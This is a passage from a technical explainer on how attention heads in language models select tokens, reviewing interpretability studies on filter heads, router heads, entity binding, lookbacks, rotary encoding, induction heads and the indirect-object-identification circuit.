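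With all 79 queries copied, the model chose the expected item in 86.3% of cases, and that item's logit rose by an average of 9.03. Copying queries from the same number of random heads or ordinary induction heads never produced the expected item.

The copied queries might still have carried the source answer, since a query that encoded "plum" could match "peach" because the two words are similar. To rule this out, the researchers used source prompts that asked for a fruit but had none in the list. The copied queries still worked in 80% of cases, so they must carry the criterion. The sum of a fruit query and a vehicle query also worked as a request for either one, and the model chose the only fitting item in a list in 65% of cases. The criterion seems to occupy only a few directions within each query.

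### What happens without these heads

A mask trained to produce a particular answer might select heads that can force the answer but don't normally contribute to it. Ablation tests this directly. Sen Sharma and colleagues forced the chosen heads to attend only to the start token when the model was about to answer. They repeated the search for six tasks and used only examples that the intact model got right:

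| Task | Heads ablated | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Give its letter (multiple choice) | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

In the basic task, accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing among five items, so no backup mechanism made up for the loss. The multiple-choice result is harder to interpret because accuracy was 0.4%, while guessing among six letters would give about 17%. This suggests that the ablation does more than remove information about the right item. It may, for example, disrupt the format of the answer.

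Counting and presence checks barely depended on the heads found for them. For presence checks, copying the queries also had little effect, so the model must reach the answer some other way. But heads found on counting partly transferred to the selection tasks, which suggests that counting uses some of the same mechanisms.

The two kinds of test can give different results. Function vector heads, which carry a summary of the task shown by the examples in a prompt, transferred the criterion in only 0.2% of cases, but ablating 79 of them lowered accuracy to 88.3%. They may supply something else the task requires, such as the expected form of the answer.

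### Swapping the keys

To find out what the heads match the query against, Sen Sharma and colleagues copied the fruit query as before and also swapped the keys of two items in the destination list. In the list "truck, drum, peach, lamp", "peach" and "lamp" exchange keys but keep their own values. If the heads match the query against the keys, they should now attend to "lamp" and pass on its value, and the model should answer "lamp", which is neither a fruit nor a vehicle.

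The model chose the item with the swapped key in 432 of 552 cases, or 78%. This is strong evidence that the choice depends on a match between the criterion in the query and the item's properties in its key. The test covered only single-token items.

The keys also limit what the heads can do. Copied queries selected people by nationality in 50% of cases and landmarks by country in 58%. When the prompt first told the model to recall the nationalities or countries, these figures rose to 63% and 67%. This instruction came before the list, so the model could add the relevant fact to each item's vector as it processed the list. For rhymes, copied queries worked in only 4.1% of cases, even though the evaluation included only rhyming questions that the model answered correctly. The model therefore has another way to find rhymes, and these heads select by meaning.

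Other models have similar heads. In Gemma-27B, copied queries worked in 82% of cases for object categories but in 1.8% for rhymes. They also worked between languages, succeeding 76% to 85% of the time for every pairing of English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai. Results for objects and professions were comparable in Llama-8B and Gemma-9B.

### A second route through match flags

When the question comes before the list, copying queries mostly fails, although the model is just as accurate. Sen Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the item-by-item checks described earlier. They argue that each check leaves a match flag in the item's residual vectors, so at the end the model only has to find the flagged item.

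They first tried to erase the flags by replacing each item's vectors in every layer with vectors for the same word from a neutral text that asked no question. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first but stayed at 96% when it came last, so the replacement itself did little harm. Since 46% is still well above chance for a list of five items, the flags can't be the model's only source of information.

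They then planted a flag on the wrong item. Take the list "truck, drum, peach, lamp" after the question "Find the vehicle". The experiment combines two changes:

1. In every layer, the vectors for "drum" come from a run that asked for a musical instrument, so "drum" carries a match flag. The vectors for the other items come from runs whose questions they didn't match, so they carry none.
2. In one layer, the vectors at the last two tokens come from a run that asked for a fruit.

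If the model compared the items with a criterion at the end, it should answer "truck" or "peach", depending on which question it followed. If it looked for a flag, it should answer "drum", which fits neither question. When the second change was in an early or middle layer, the model consistently chose the item with the planted flag. In late layers, the last tokens already hold the final decision, so copying their vectors transfers the source answer.

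When the researchers repeated the experiment with the question last, planting the flag had almost no effect. This control is less informative than it looks, because the causal mask prevents the items from attending to a question that comes after them. If the list is the same, the exchanged vectors are therefore identical. The neutral-text experiment is a better control because it does change the items' vectors.

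The two routes operate side by side. In Llama-70B, copying queries from prompts with the question first into prompts with the question last still worked in 40% of cases. In Gemma-27B, this worked in 19% of cases, but copying in the opposite direction worked in 41%. Gemma's filter heads can therefore still select an item when the question comes first, if they receive a strong enough query. Researchers who tested only one order would have found one of these routes and could easily have mistaken it for the whole mechanism.

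### Router heads and an altered token

In these list experiments, the words of the prompt determine which item is right. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, removed that clue by changing a token's internal vector without changing the text. The prompt listed ten labeled words. In some runs, they added a concept vector to the residual stream at one of the words. They built this vector from the difference between the model's activations for "Tell me about" followed by the concept and its average activations for other words. The model had to give the label of the altered position or answer "none".

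The added vector was three to six times as long as the original. The researchers tested only concepts that the model had located well in earlier trials, so the results don't cover concepts in general. Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, Qwen3-4B named the right position in 54% of altered runs, Llama-3.1-8B in 44% and Gemma-3-12B in 66%. With random vectors of the same size, the models named the right position in 7% of runs or less, so they weren't just reacting to the size of the change.

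To find the heads responsible, the researchers took a run with an altered token and replaced one head's output at the last token with its output from the unaltered run. For most heads, this made almost no difference. The largest drops in accuracy came from one or two heads in a single layer of each model. The researchers call these router heads. After the alteration, they attended more to the token immediately after the altered one but not to the altered token, so earlier layers had presumably moved the signal forward one position.

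The researchers then altered the token at one position but forced the router heads to put all their attention on the token after a different candidate. If this attention only correlated with the answer and did not cause it, the model should still have reported the altered position.

| Answer after redirecting attention | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The position chosen by the researchers | 63.2% | 70.0% | 36.0% |
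| The altered position | 1.6% | 3.9% | 27.6% |
| Another position | 2.3% | 8.2% | 5.5% |
| "None" | 32.9% | 17.9% | 30.8% |

In Qwen and Llama, the answer largely followed the heads' attention to a position where nothing had been altered. The heads must therefore pass on information that identifies the position, and the alteration matters mainly because it determines where they attend. The evidence from Gemma is weaker. When the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in order, the setting the researchers had used to choose the heads, Gemma still named the altered position more often (47%) than the one its router heads attended to (36%), so other components evidently carry the position in this setting too. The intervention is also somewhat artificial because it gives one token an attention weight of exactly 1, which a softmax never does when other tokens are available.

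Router heads don't explain the frequent "none" answers. For these, Zou and colleagues trained masks like the one used for filter heads, but over head outputs in the middle layers and with a fixed size of 32 heads. Restoring the selected "gate heads" to their unaltered outputs raised the share of "none" answers from 38% to 82% in Qwen, from 25% to 61% in Llama and from 24% to 81% in Gemma. Random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had less effect. A second mask, trained to make the model report a position when nothing had changed, shared only 16 to 18 of its 32 heads with the first. A learned mask therefore finds heads that work for one intervention, but a different set may work for a closely related one.

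Finally, the researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with one position altered, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with a different position altered. The models named the position altered in the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials, and the position altered in the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%. The gate heads mainly affect whether the model reports a change, while the router heads' attention largely determines which position it names.

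## Telling whether a head matches by content, position or pointer

Ablation or patching can show that a head causes the model to pick a certain word without showing how the head finds that word. Take the prompt "The bottle is in box K, the pen is in box M, the ball is in box Q, and the rock is in box T. What is in box M?" Suppose a head at the last token puts most of its weight on "pen". The head might be matching on the word's place as the second object, on its pairing with M, or on "pen" itself, if an earlier step has already identified it as the answer.

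All of these rules give "pen" here, and they give the same answer on any similar prompt that the model answers correctly, so more correct answers can't distinguish them. But they should fail in different circumstances. A rule based on an object's place in the list may become unreliable when the list is long, and one based on the box's name may become unreliable when several boxes have similar names.

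### Three mechanisms for retrieving a bound item

Linking each object to its own box is called entity binding. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested three ways a model could use such links. They call an object and its box a group.

- The **positional** mechanism works out the index of the group, here 2, and retrieves the object at that index.
- The **lexical** mechanism keeps the queried word, "M", and retrieves the object from the group that contains it.
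- The **reflexive** mechanism keeps a pointer to the answer token, "pen", and retrieves the token that the pointer refers to.

The causal mask explains why the reflexive mechanism is useful, even though the model seems to need the answer before it can search for it. "Pen" comes before "M", so the vector at "pen" can't contain anything about its box, and a head that searches for "M" finds no match there. "M" comes later and can store a pointer to "pen". When "M" appears again in the question, the model copies this pointer from the first "M" to the second and then to the last token, where a head can use it to find "pen". The reverse question, "Which box is the pen in?", doesn't need this pointer, because the answer "M" comes after "pen" and its vector can hold a copy of "pen".

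Attention knockout in Gemma-2-2B supports this account. When the answer came first in its group, the knockout stopped the queried word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. Doing this in layers 8 to 12 cut accuracy to 6%. When the answer came last, the knockout stopped the queried word from attending to any item in the list, in every layer, and accuracy was still 90%.

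### Separating the mechanisms with reordered prompts

Activation patching can separate the mechanisms if the two prompts contain the same words in different arrangements. This pair follows Gur-Arieh and colleagues' design:

| | List | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source prompt | bottle in Q, ball in M, pen in K, rock in T | What is in box K? | pen |
| Destination prompt | bottle in K, pen in M, ball in Q, rock in T | What is in box T? | rock |

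The researcher copies the residual vector at the last token from the source run into the destination run. If the vector carries the index, 3, the model should answer "ball", the third object in the destination list. If it carries the queried word, "K", the model should answer "bottle". If it carries a pointer to the source answer, the model should answer "pen". An answer of "rock" would mean the copy had no effect.

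The answer "pen" is ambiguous, because the copied vector might hold either a pointer to the answer or the answer itself. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used source prompts whose answer did not appear in the destination prompt. If "pen" became "coin" in the source list, a vector that held the answer would make the model say "coin", while a pointer to "coin" would have nothing to refer to. The model did not say the missing word when they patched the same layer as before, but it did when they patched the next layer. The model can therefore name a word that is absent from the prompt, and it failed to do so at the earlier layer because the vector there held a pointer.

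This experiment shows what information the last token carries, but not which heads use it. After locating a head, a researcher could classify it by copying only its query between the same two prompts, as Sen Sharma and colleagues did to show that filter heads match by meaning.

### How the mix changes along the list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two tasks, one about boxes and one about musicians, and two of the models on eight more tasks. Most lists had 20 groups.

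The positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when the copied index pointed to the start or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers. Many of the other answers matched none of the mechanisms exactly but fell close to the copied index, as if the model were using an approximate position. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) repeated the positional test on the same model with a task about people filling containers, and also found that position explained the answers well at the edges of the list and poorly in the middle.

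For groups in the middle, the model relied mainly on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, and the order of words within a group determined which mattered more. In "John performed rock music on the piano", the model used mainly the reflexive mechanism to retrieve "John", mainly the lexical one to retrieve "piano", and both to retrieve "rock". The lexical signal was also stronger when it pointed to a group near the copied index, so imprecise information about position may still help the model choose.

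Longer lists usually mean longer prompts, so the researchers padded the shorter lists with irrelevant sentences until they were as long as the list of 20. The results changed little, so the number of groups matters more than the length of the text. With 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except at the first group. The researchers suggest this could explain why models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

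### Predicting answers from all three mechanisms

To test whether these mechanisms are enough to explain the model's choices, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results of patching. It gives the item in group $i$ a logit

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, with a width $\sigma$ that depends on the place in the list. The lexical and reflexive terms add only to $i_L$ and $i_R$ respectively, each by an amount that also depends on the group's place.

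They compared the formula's probabilities with Gemma-2-2B's on the music task, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap:

| Version of the formula | Retrieving the person | Retrieving the genre | Retrieving the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
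| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, as an exact index | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper mainly compares the full formula, which scores 0.95, with an exact index, which scores 0.44 and which it treats as the prevailing view. This comparison exaggerates the contribution of the new mechanisms, because an exact index gives every other group a probability of zero and so scores badly whenever the model gives those groups even a little probability. Allowing the position to be vague raises the average to about 0.76 without any lexical or reflexive term. The two new mechanisms account for the rest of the improvement, and in the table each matters most where word order makes it useful.

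For each combination of indices, the formula predicts the model's probabilities averaged over 150 patched runs, so a score of 0.95 doesn't mean that it predicts 95% of individual answers.

### Binding identifiers

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed an earlier explanation, in which the model gives both members of a pair the same abstract label, called a binding identifier. In the box example, "bottle" and "K" would share one identifier, and "pen" and "M" another. To answer a question about M, the model would look for the object with M's identifier.

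They proposed that the model simply adds the identifier to the vector for the word:

$$\Gamma(w, k) = f(w) + b(k)$$

where $f(w)$ represents the word and $b(k)$ the identifier of pair $k$. If so, the average difference between words in the first and second pairs should equal $b(2) - b(1)$. Adding this difference to one word and subtracting it from the other should exchange their identifiers.

The researchers tried this in LLaMA-30B with two people and the countries they live in. Without any change, the model gave the right country at least 99% of the time. When they swapped the identifiers of either the countries or the people, accuracy fell to 3% or less because the model now paired each person with the wrong country. Swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

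These identifiers also worked across tasks. With three pairs, where chance is 33%, identifiers taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the task about countries, and identifiers from a task about fruit gave 80%. However, Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task where the model used another method instead of binding identifiers.

Feng and Steinhardt changed the rotary positions of the words after the model had processed them, and the model still paired them correctly. This seems to contradict the positional mechanism, but the two are compatible if the model writes each pair's index into the residual stream as it reads the list, since moving the words afterwards leaves that index unchanged. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) supports this reading. It finds a subspace of the activations that mainly encodes the order of the items, and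 changing this "ordering ID" changes which items the model pairs. Feng and Steinhardt couldn't have distinguished an abstract label from an ordinal number, because they estimated each identifier by averaging over pairs at the same place in the list.

In a list of two pairs, both pairs are at an edge, where the positional signal is strongest, so binding identifiers remain a good explanation of how models handle short lists. They don't explain the lexical and reflexive answers in longer lists.

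### Looking back for information

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied how a model uses such identifiers to fetch an answer. In each story, two characters each filled a container with a drink, and the model was asked what one of them believed a container held. It had to answer "unknown" if the character could not have known.

In a lookback, the model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token alongside the payload, which is information the model may need. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. An attention head forms a query from the pointer and a key from the address. Because these match, the head attends to the earlier token and copies the payload to the later one.

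Llama-3-70B answered the question in two lookbacks. The first used the ordering IDs of the character and the container to retrieve the ordering ID of the drink. The second used that ID to retrieve the word for the drink. For the box question, the equivalent would be finding that M belongs to the second group, then fetching the second object.

The clearest evidence comes from copying the last token's vector from one story to another. In one pair, the destination story mentioned beer first and coffee second, and the right answer was "coffee". In the source story, the right answer was the first drink, "tea". Copying the vector at any layer from 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which was correct in neither story. The vector must have carried an instruction to retrieve the first drink. Copying it after layer 56 produced "tea", so by then the model had retrieved the word. Each experiment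 used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly.

A third lookback appeared when the story said that one character could see what the other did. The model seemed to mark that sentence with a visibility ID and later use the ID to retrieve information about the observed character. Because the stories had only two characters, Prakash and colleagues couldn't determine exactly what the model retrieved.

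The lookback account explains how a pointer leads a head to a token. It is compatible with all three mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe, which differ in what the pointer contains: an index, a word or a reference to the answer. It also fits *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), which finds that models reread a link from the original text when it is needed rather than keeping it in a lasting store. There, a probe could barely tell the colours assigned to one object from those assigned to another, and after about 16 filler sentences it could no longer tell them apart.

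### How rotary encoding supports both kinds of matching

A head can also use position through rotary encoding, without an ordering ID. To attend to the previous token, it can give every token roughly the same key and rotate the query so that it lines up with that key at a distance of one token. Barbero and colleagues prove that this construction works, and the previous-token heads they found in Gemma 7B closely resemble it.

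For the fastest pair of entries, which turns by one radian per token, the contribution to the score at distance $r$ is then proportional to $\cos(r-1)$. This is 1 at the previous token, 0.54 at a distance of two and −0.42 at a distance of three. But it rises back to 0.96 at a distance of seven, so the head needs several pairs with different speeds to single out the previous token. This design is impossible without rotary encoding, because repeated tokens with identical vectors would get identical scores.

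The slowest-rotating pairs suit matching by meaning because they barely turn over short distances. But over 128,000 tokens, even the slowest pair makes about two full turns in the standard setting, so a good match can lower a token's score. Removing the rotation from the slowest quarter of the pairs in a 2-billion-parameter model slightly lowered its perplexity on one dataset, from 4.463 to 4.441, and left it almost unchanged on another.

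One head in Gemma 7B used both kinds of pairs. It attended to the previous token only if that token was an apostrophe, and otherwise mostly to the start token.

In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) test whether a head attends by position or by content. They swap blocks of the input and measure whether the attention stays in place or moves with the content. When contents move to new positions, a purely positional head keeps the same attention score at each position, while a purely symbolic head keeps the same score for each content. The paper proves that a head can do both only if it gives every earlier token the same score.

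When the test was run on Gemma-2-2B with 256 names, each assigned a colour, symbolic behaviour went with slow pairs and positional behaviour with moderately fast ones. The fastest pairs tended to produce nearly even attention, which scores highly on both measures. In small models, restricting a head to slow pairs made it fail at positional tasks, and restricting it to fast pairs made it fail at symbolic ones, so the link is causal at least in those models.

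In this test, "positional" describes heads that attend to a fixed place or distance, which is different from using the positional mechanism. Suppose the pen and its box swap places with the ball and its box, and the question is still "What is in box M?" A head that uses the positional mechanism receives a new index, 3, and attends to the pen at its new place. The test would therefore class it as symbolic, along with heads that use the lexical or reflexive mechanism. Swapping blocks can identify positional heads in the test's sense, but separating the three retrieval mechanisms requires patching between reordered prompts.

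### Models with rotary encoding in only some layers

Many recent models vary their position encoding between layers, and this seems to change which mechanism they use. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the patching test on 22 models and 29 tasks. Among answers that matched one of the three mechanisms, the positional mechanism accounted for the largest share in each of the 13 models with uniform rotary encoding, while either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism accounted for the largest share in each of the nine hybrid models. The positional share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5-72B to 22% in a small Gemma 4 model.

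The division between uniform and hybrid models is less sharp than this suggests. When the results are converted to shares, position accounts for 37% in Llama-3.1-8B, the least positional uniform model, and 35% in Command R7B, the most positional hybrid. The shares leave out answers that matched no mechanism. If those answers fell near the copied index, as they did for Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the method underestimates the role of position.

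A comparison of three models with 665 million parameters each and the same training gives stronger evidence. On the box task, the positional mechanism explained 17.6% of answers in the model with rotary encoding and full attention in every layer, and 19.4% when half the layers had a sliding window of 128 tokens. When the layers with full attention also had no rotary encoding, the positional share fell to 10.0% and the lexical share rose from 46.6% to 68.6%. In this third model, a probe could recover an item's place in the list with 82.7% accuracy, down from 94.8% in the first model, but it could still recover which object went with which box about 99% of the time.

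The model without rotary encoding in its full-attention layers was much better at finding several values stored under one key, scoring 80.8 against the uniform model's 35.0. It was worse at choosing one key from four, scoring 88.2 against 97.0 when the keys had no words in common and 57.4 against 84.6 when they shared two of their four words. Enouen and Galhotra attribute this to the shift towards matching by meaning. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model with sliding windows and rotary encoding everywhere also fell to 75.4 on the harder version, although it relied on position at least as much as the uniform model.

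Matching by content may work better in longer texts. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Alegría and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on two versions of the same reasoning task. The number version required both positional and symbolic heads, while the letter version required only symbolic ones. In their analysis, the two kinds differ in how well they handle longer sequences, and Enouen and Galhotra summarise the result as favouring symbolic heads.

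### Finding an answer letter by its place in the order

Multiple-choice questions add another step, because the model has to convert its answer into a letter. Suppose the question is "What is in box Q?" and the options are (A) rock, (B) bottle, (C) ball and (D) pen. A head that attends to "C" might select it as the label next to "ball", as the third label or as the letter C.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found heads in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that attend from the last token to the letter of the correct option and raise that letter's logit. An earlier head appears to supply much of their query by moving information from the correct option's text to the last token.

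On ordinary questions, Lieberum and colleagues could reduce the queries and keys of these "correct letter" heads to three dimensions without loss of performance. Experiments with altered prompts suggested that these dimensions encode whether a token is a label and, at least partly, its place in the list. For the box question, the query would then represent something like "the third label". But when the researchers replaced A to D with random letters, this encoding explained only part of the heads' behaviour. With the usual labels, the third option always has the third letter of the alphabet, so a head could use either the option's position or its letter.

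In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) separated an option's place in the list from its letter by shuffling the letters while leaving the options in order. They trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B to predict the winning option. In the middle layers, just after the last option, the probes could still identify the winning option's place but not its new letter. In the late layers, close to where the model writes its answer, they could identify the letter but not the place. The models therefore seem to choose an option by its place first, then find the matching letter.

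In Llama, the vectors at the label letters mainly reflected the order of the options, but in Qwen, shuffling the letters changed the pattern substantially. This suggests that Qwen's vectors mix place in the list with alphabetical order. A head in Qwen that seems to find "the third option" should therefore be tested with shuffled letters before anyone concludes that it counts options.

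## Tracing which earlier components shape the query and the key

If a head finds its target by matching an index or a pointer, some earlier component must have written that index or pointer into the residual stream, and the next step is to find that component. When it is also a head, the two heads compose. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three types of composition, in which the earlier head's output changes the later head's query (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition). Q- and K-composition affect where the later head attends, while V-composition affects only what it passes on. In V-composition, the pair therefore works like one extra head that moves information in two steps.

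### The induction circuit, token by token

The induction circuit is the simplest example of K-composition. Take the prompt about Aunt Sally, and suppose a small two-layer model has to continue "visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and records what it finds:

| Token | Record added by the previous-token head |
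|---|---|
| Aunt (first) | "visiting" came before |
| Sally | "Aunt" came before |
| . | "Sally" came before |
| sad | "feeling" came before |
| Aunt (last) | a comma came before |

The induction head in the second layer computes its query at the last "Aunt" from the token itself and its keys from the records. Only the key at "Sally" matches, so the head attends to "Sally" and its OV circuit raises that word's logit.

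The induction head's attention map shows a large weight on "Sally" and perhaps none on the first "Aunt", although the match depends on that word.

The match corresponds to one term of the attention score. If the previous-token head $p$ puts all its weight on the preceding token, it adds $W_O^p W_V^p\, x_{j-1}$ to the residual stream at token $j$. Leaving normalisation and position aside, this contributes

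$$\frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K \left(W_O^p W_V^p\right) x_{j-1}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

to the induction head's score for token $j$. The term compares the current token with the one before $j$, and it is large when they are the same word. A one-layer model can't produce this term, because its keys contain only each token's own embedding.

Q-composition can give the same result. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a first-layer head that attends from the last "Aunt" to the first and copies the first one's position. The later head uses this position in its query to attend to the next token. This requires position vectors in the residual stream, which rotary encoding doesn't add.

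Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in small two-layer models without MLPs. They looked for composition in the weights alone, by measuring how strongly a later head's matrices read from the directions an earlier head writes to. For K-composition, the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert W_Q^\top W_K\, W_O^p W_V^p \rVert_F}{\lVert W_Q^\top W_K \rVert_F\; \lVert W_O^p W_V^p \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They subtracted the value expected for random matrices. In the model they studied, the only substantial composition was K-composition between one previous-token head and several second-layer heads. A software bug introduced an error into their original figure, but a separate test supports the mechanism. The second-layer heads also worked on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of which words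 usually go together is useless.

### How induction heads form in training

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by that test. On repeated random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit.

The researchers followed 34 models through training and found that induction heads appear abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, as measured by the difference in prediction loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. This gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the later position. Some predictions got worse, however. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is twice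 followed by "Dursley", and after the change the models were worse at predicting "Potter" when "Mrs Potter" appeared.

One-layer models never developed induction heads, which fits the explanation that their keys can't include the previous token. Olsson and colleagues tested this by letting each head mix the previous token's key into the current one:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

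Here $\alpha$ is a learned number and $\sigma$ maps it into the range from 0 to 1. With this change, one-layer models did show the jump in learning from context, and deeper models showed it earlier in training. This is good evidence that the models needed a key containing the previous token.

Olsson and colleagues did not show that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. Ablations support that claim in small models without MLPs, but they had only correlations for their largest models, sometimes from just 15 training checkpoints. Something more general, such as the ability to compose heads at all, could have appeared at the same time as induction heads and accounted for the in-context learning.

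In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied when an induction head emerges during training, using a simplified transformer and a minimal task. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter space, and found that only three of these account for the head's emergence. The time the head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length would roughly quadruple it.

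### Longer patterns

A record of one previous token isn't enough when the same word has been followed by several different words. If a text mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, a basic induction head at the next "San" attends to both "Antonio" and "Francisco".

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, built sequences with this ambiguity from random tokens. For example, the chunks "b c a" and "c b a" might both recur in random order, with "c" followed by "a" in one and by "b" in the other. Qwen2.5 models learned to predict such sequences. Some induction heads, mostly in later layers, learned to attend to the successor from the right kind of chunk, while heads in earlier layers attended to all successors alike. Ablating all induction heads reduced the two smaller models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion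 parameters, to chance performance.

To find out what guides the later heads, Saanum and colleagues ablated a head that attends to the previous token (layer 13, head 4) in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. An induction head in the next layer still attended mainly to successors but almost completely lost its ability to choose the right ones. If the ablated head had supplied only the usual record of the previous token, the induction head should have stopped finding successors, so the ablated head must have carried information from further back. The researchers suggest that a chain of previous-token heads can do this, since each one moves everything its predecessor has gathered one token forward. Other heads presumably supplied the basic record, although they didn't trace it. They found similar heads in four other models.

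This may also help explain why models have so many induction heads. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) reports that some induction heads in GPT-2 small respond mainly to long stretches of repeated text, while others also respond to short ones.

### Path patching

The induction circuit has two main parts, and researchers could largely read it from the weights, but larger circuits need another method. Ordinary activation patching doesn't show which connection matters, because a change to an early head can reach the output through dozens of later components. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching, which isolates one connection at a time.

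The researchers studied the name-completion task from the self-repair experiments, called indirect object identification (IOI). In "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small has to choose the name that isn't repeated, Mary. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one in 99.3% of cases, and the average logit difference was 3.56. For source prompts, they used sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated.

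To test whether head $h$ affects another head's query, path patching works as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. On the destination prompt, recompute the receiving head's query as if $h$ had produced its output from the source prompt. All other heads keep their original outputs, so the change can't reach the query through them.
3. Run the rest of the model with the new query and measure how far the logit difference falls.

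The researchers worked backwards from the output. They first found three heads that strongly promote the right name: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero). These name movers put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary". If one of them attended fully to a name, then over 95% of the time that name would be among the five tokens it promotes most, compared with under 20% for an average head.

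Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". They concentrated on the query at the last token because they reasoned that the key at "Mary" probably contains little about the task, since "Mary" comes before the repeated "John" that makes it the right answer. Path patching into the queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When the researchers replaced the input from all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They named these four S-inhibition heads because the heads reduce attention to the subject, "John".

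Repeating the procedure gave a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Where its heads attend | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | From the word after the first "John" to "John" | Record that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | From the second "John" to the first | Signal the repetition and where it began |
| Induction | From the second "John" to the word after the first | Send the same signal by another route |
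| S-inhibition | From the last token to the second "John" | Change the name movers' queries |
| Name mover | From the last token to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | From the last token to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Varies | Copy the name if the name movers fail |

The circuit includes all three kinds of composition. Previous-token heads affect the induction heads' keys, duplicate-token and induction heads affect the S-inhibition heads' values, and S-inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries. Induction heads usually help predict the next word, but here they help locate a repeated name.

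The S-inhibition heads send two signals. A token signal reduces the name movers' attention to the word "John", and a position signal reduces their attention to the place where "John" first appeared, whatever word is there. Together these account for the whole average difference in attention between the two names. The position signal matters more. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, cites a regression in which the position signal has a weight of 2.31 and the token signal 0.99.

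Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating "Mary", which should make the model more likely to answer "John" if it relies on detecting repetition. After they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the figure was only 0.4%, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase. The circuit is still incomplete. On its own it reproduced 87% of the logit difference, but the researchers found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. They also didn't trace the MLPs, although the model can't do the task without them.

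### What the position signal encodes

Wang and colleagues didn't establish what the position signal contains. It could encode a place in the sentence or the distance between the two occurrences of "John". Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of GPT-2's attention layers and ablated the features one at a time. The few features that mattered in a layer with induction heads seemed to depend on whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after the word "and".

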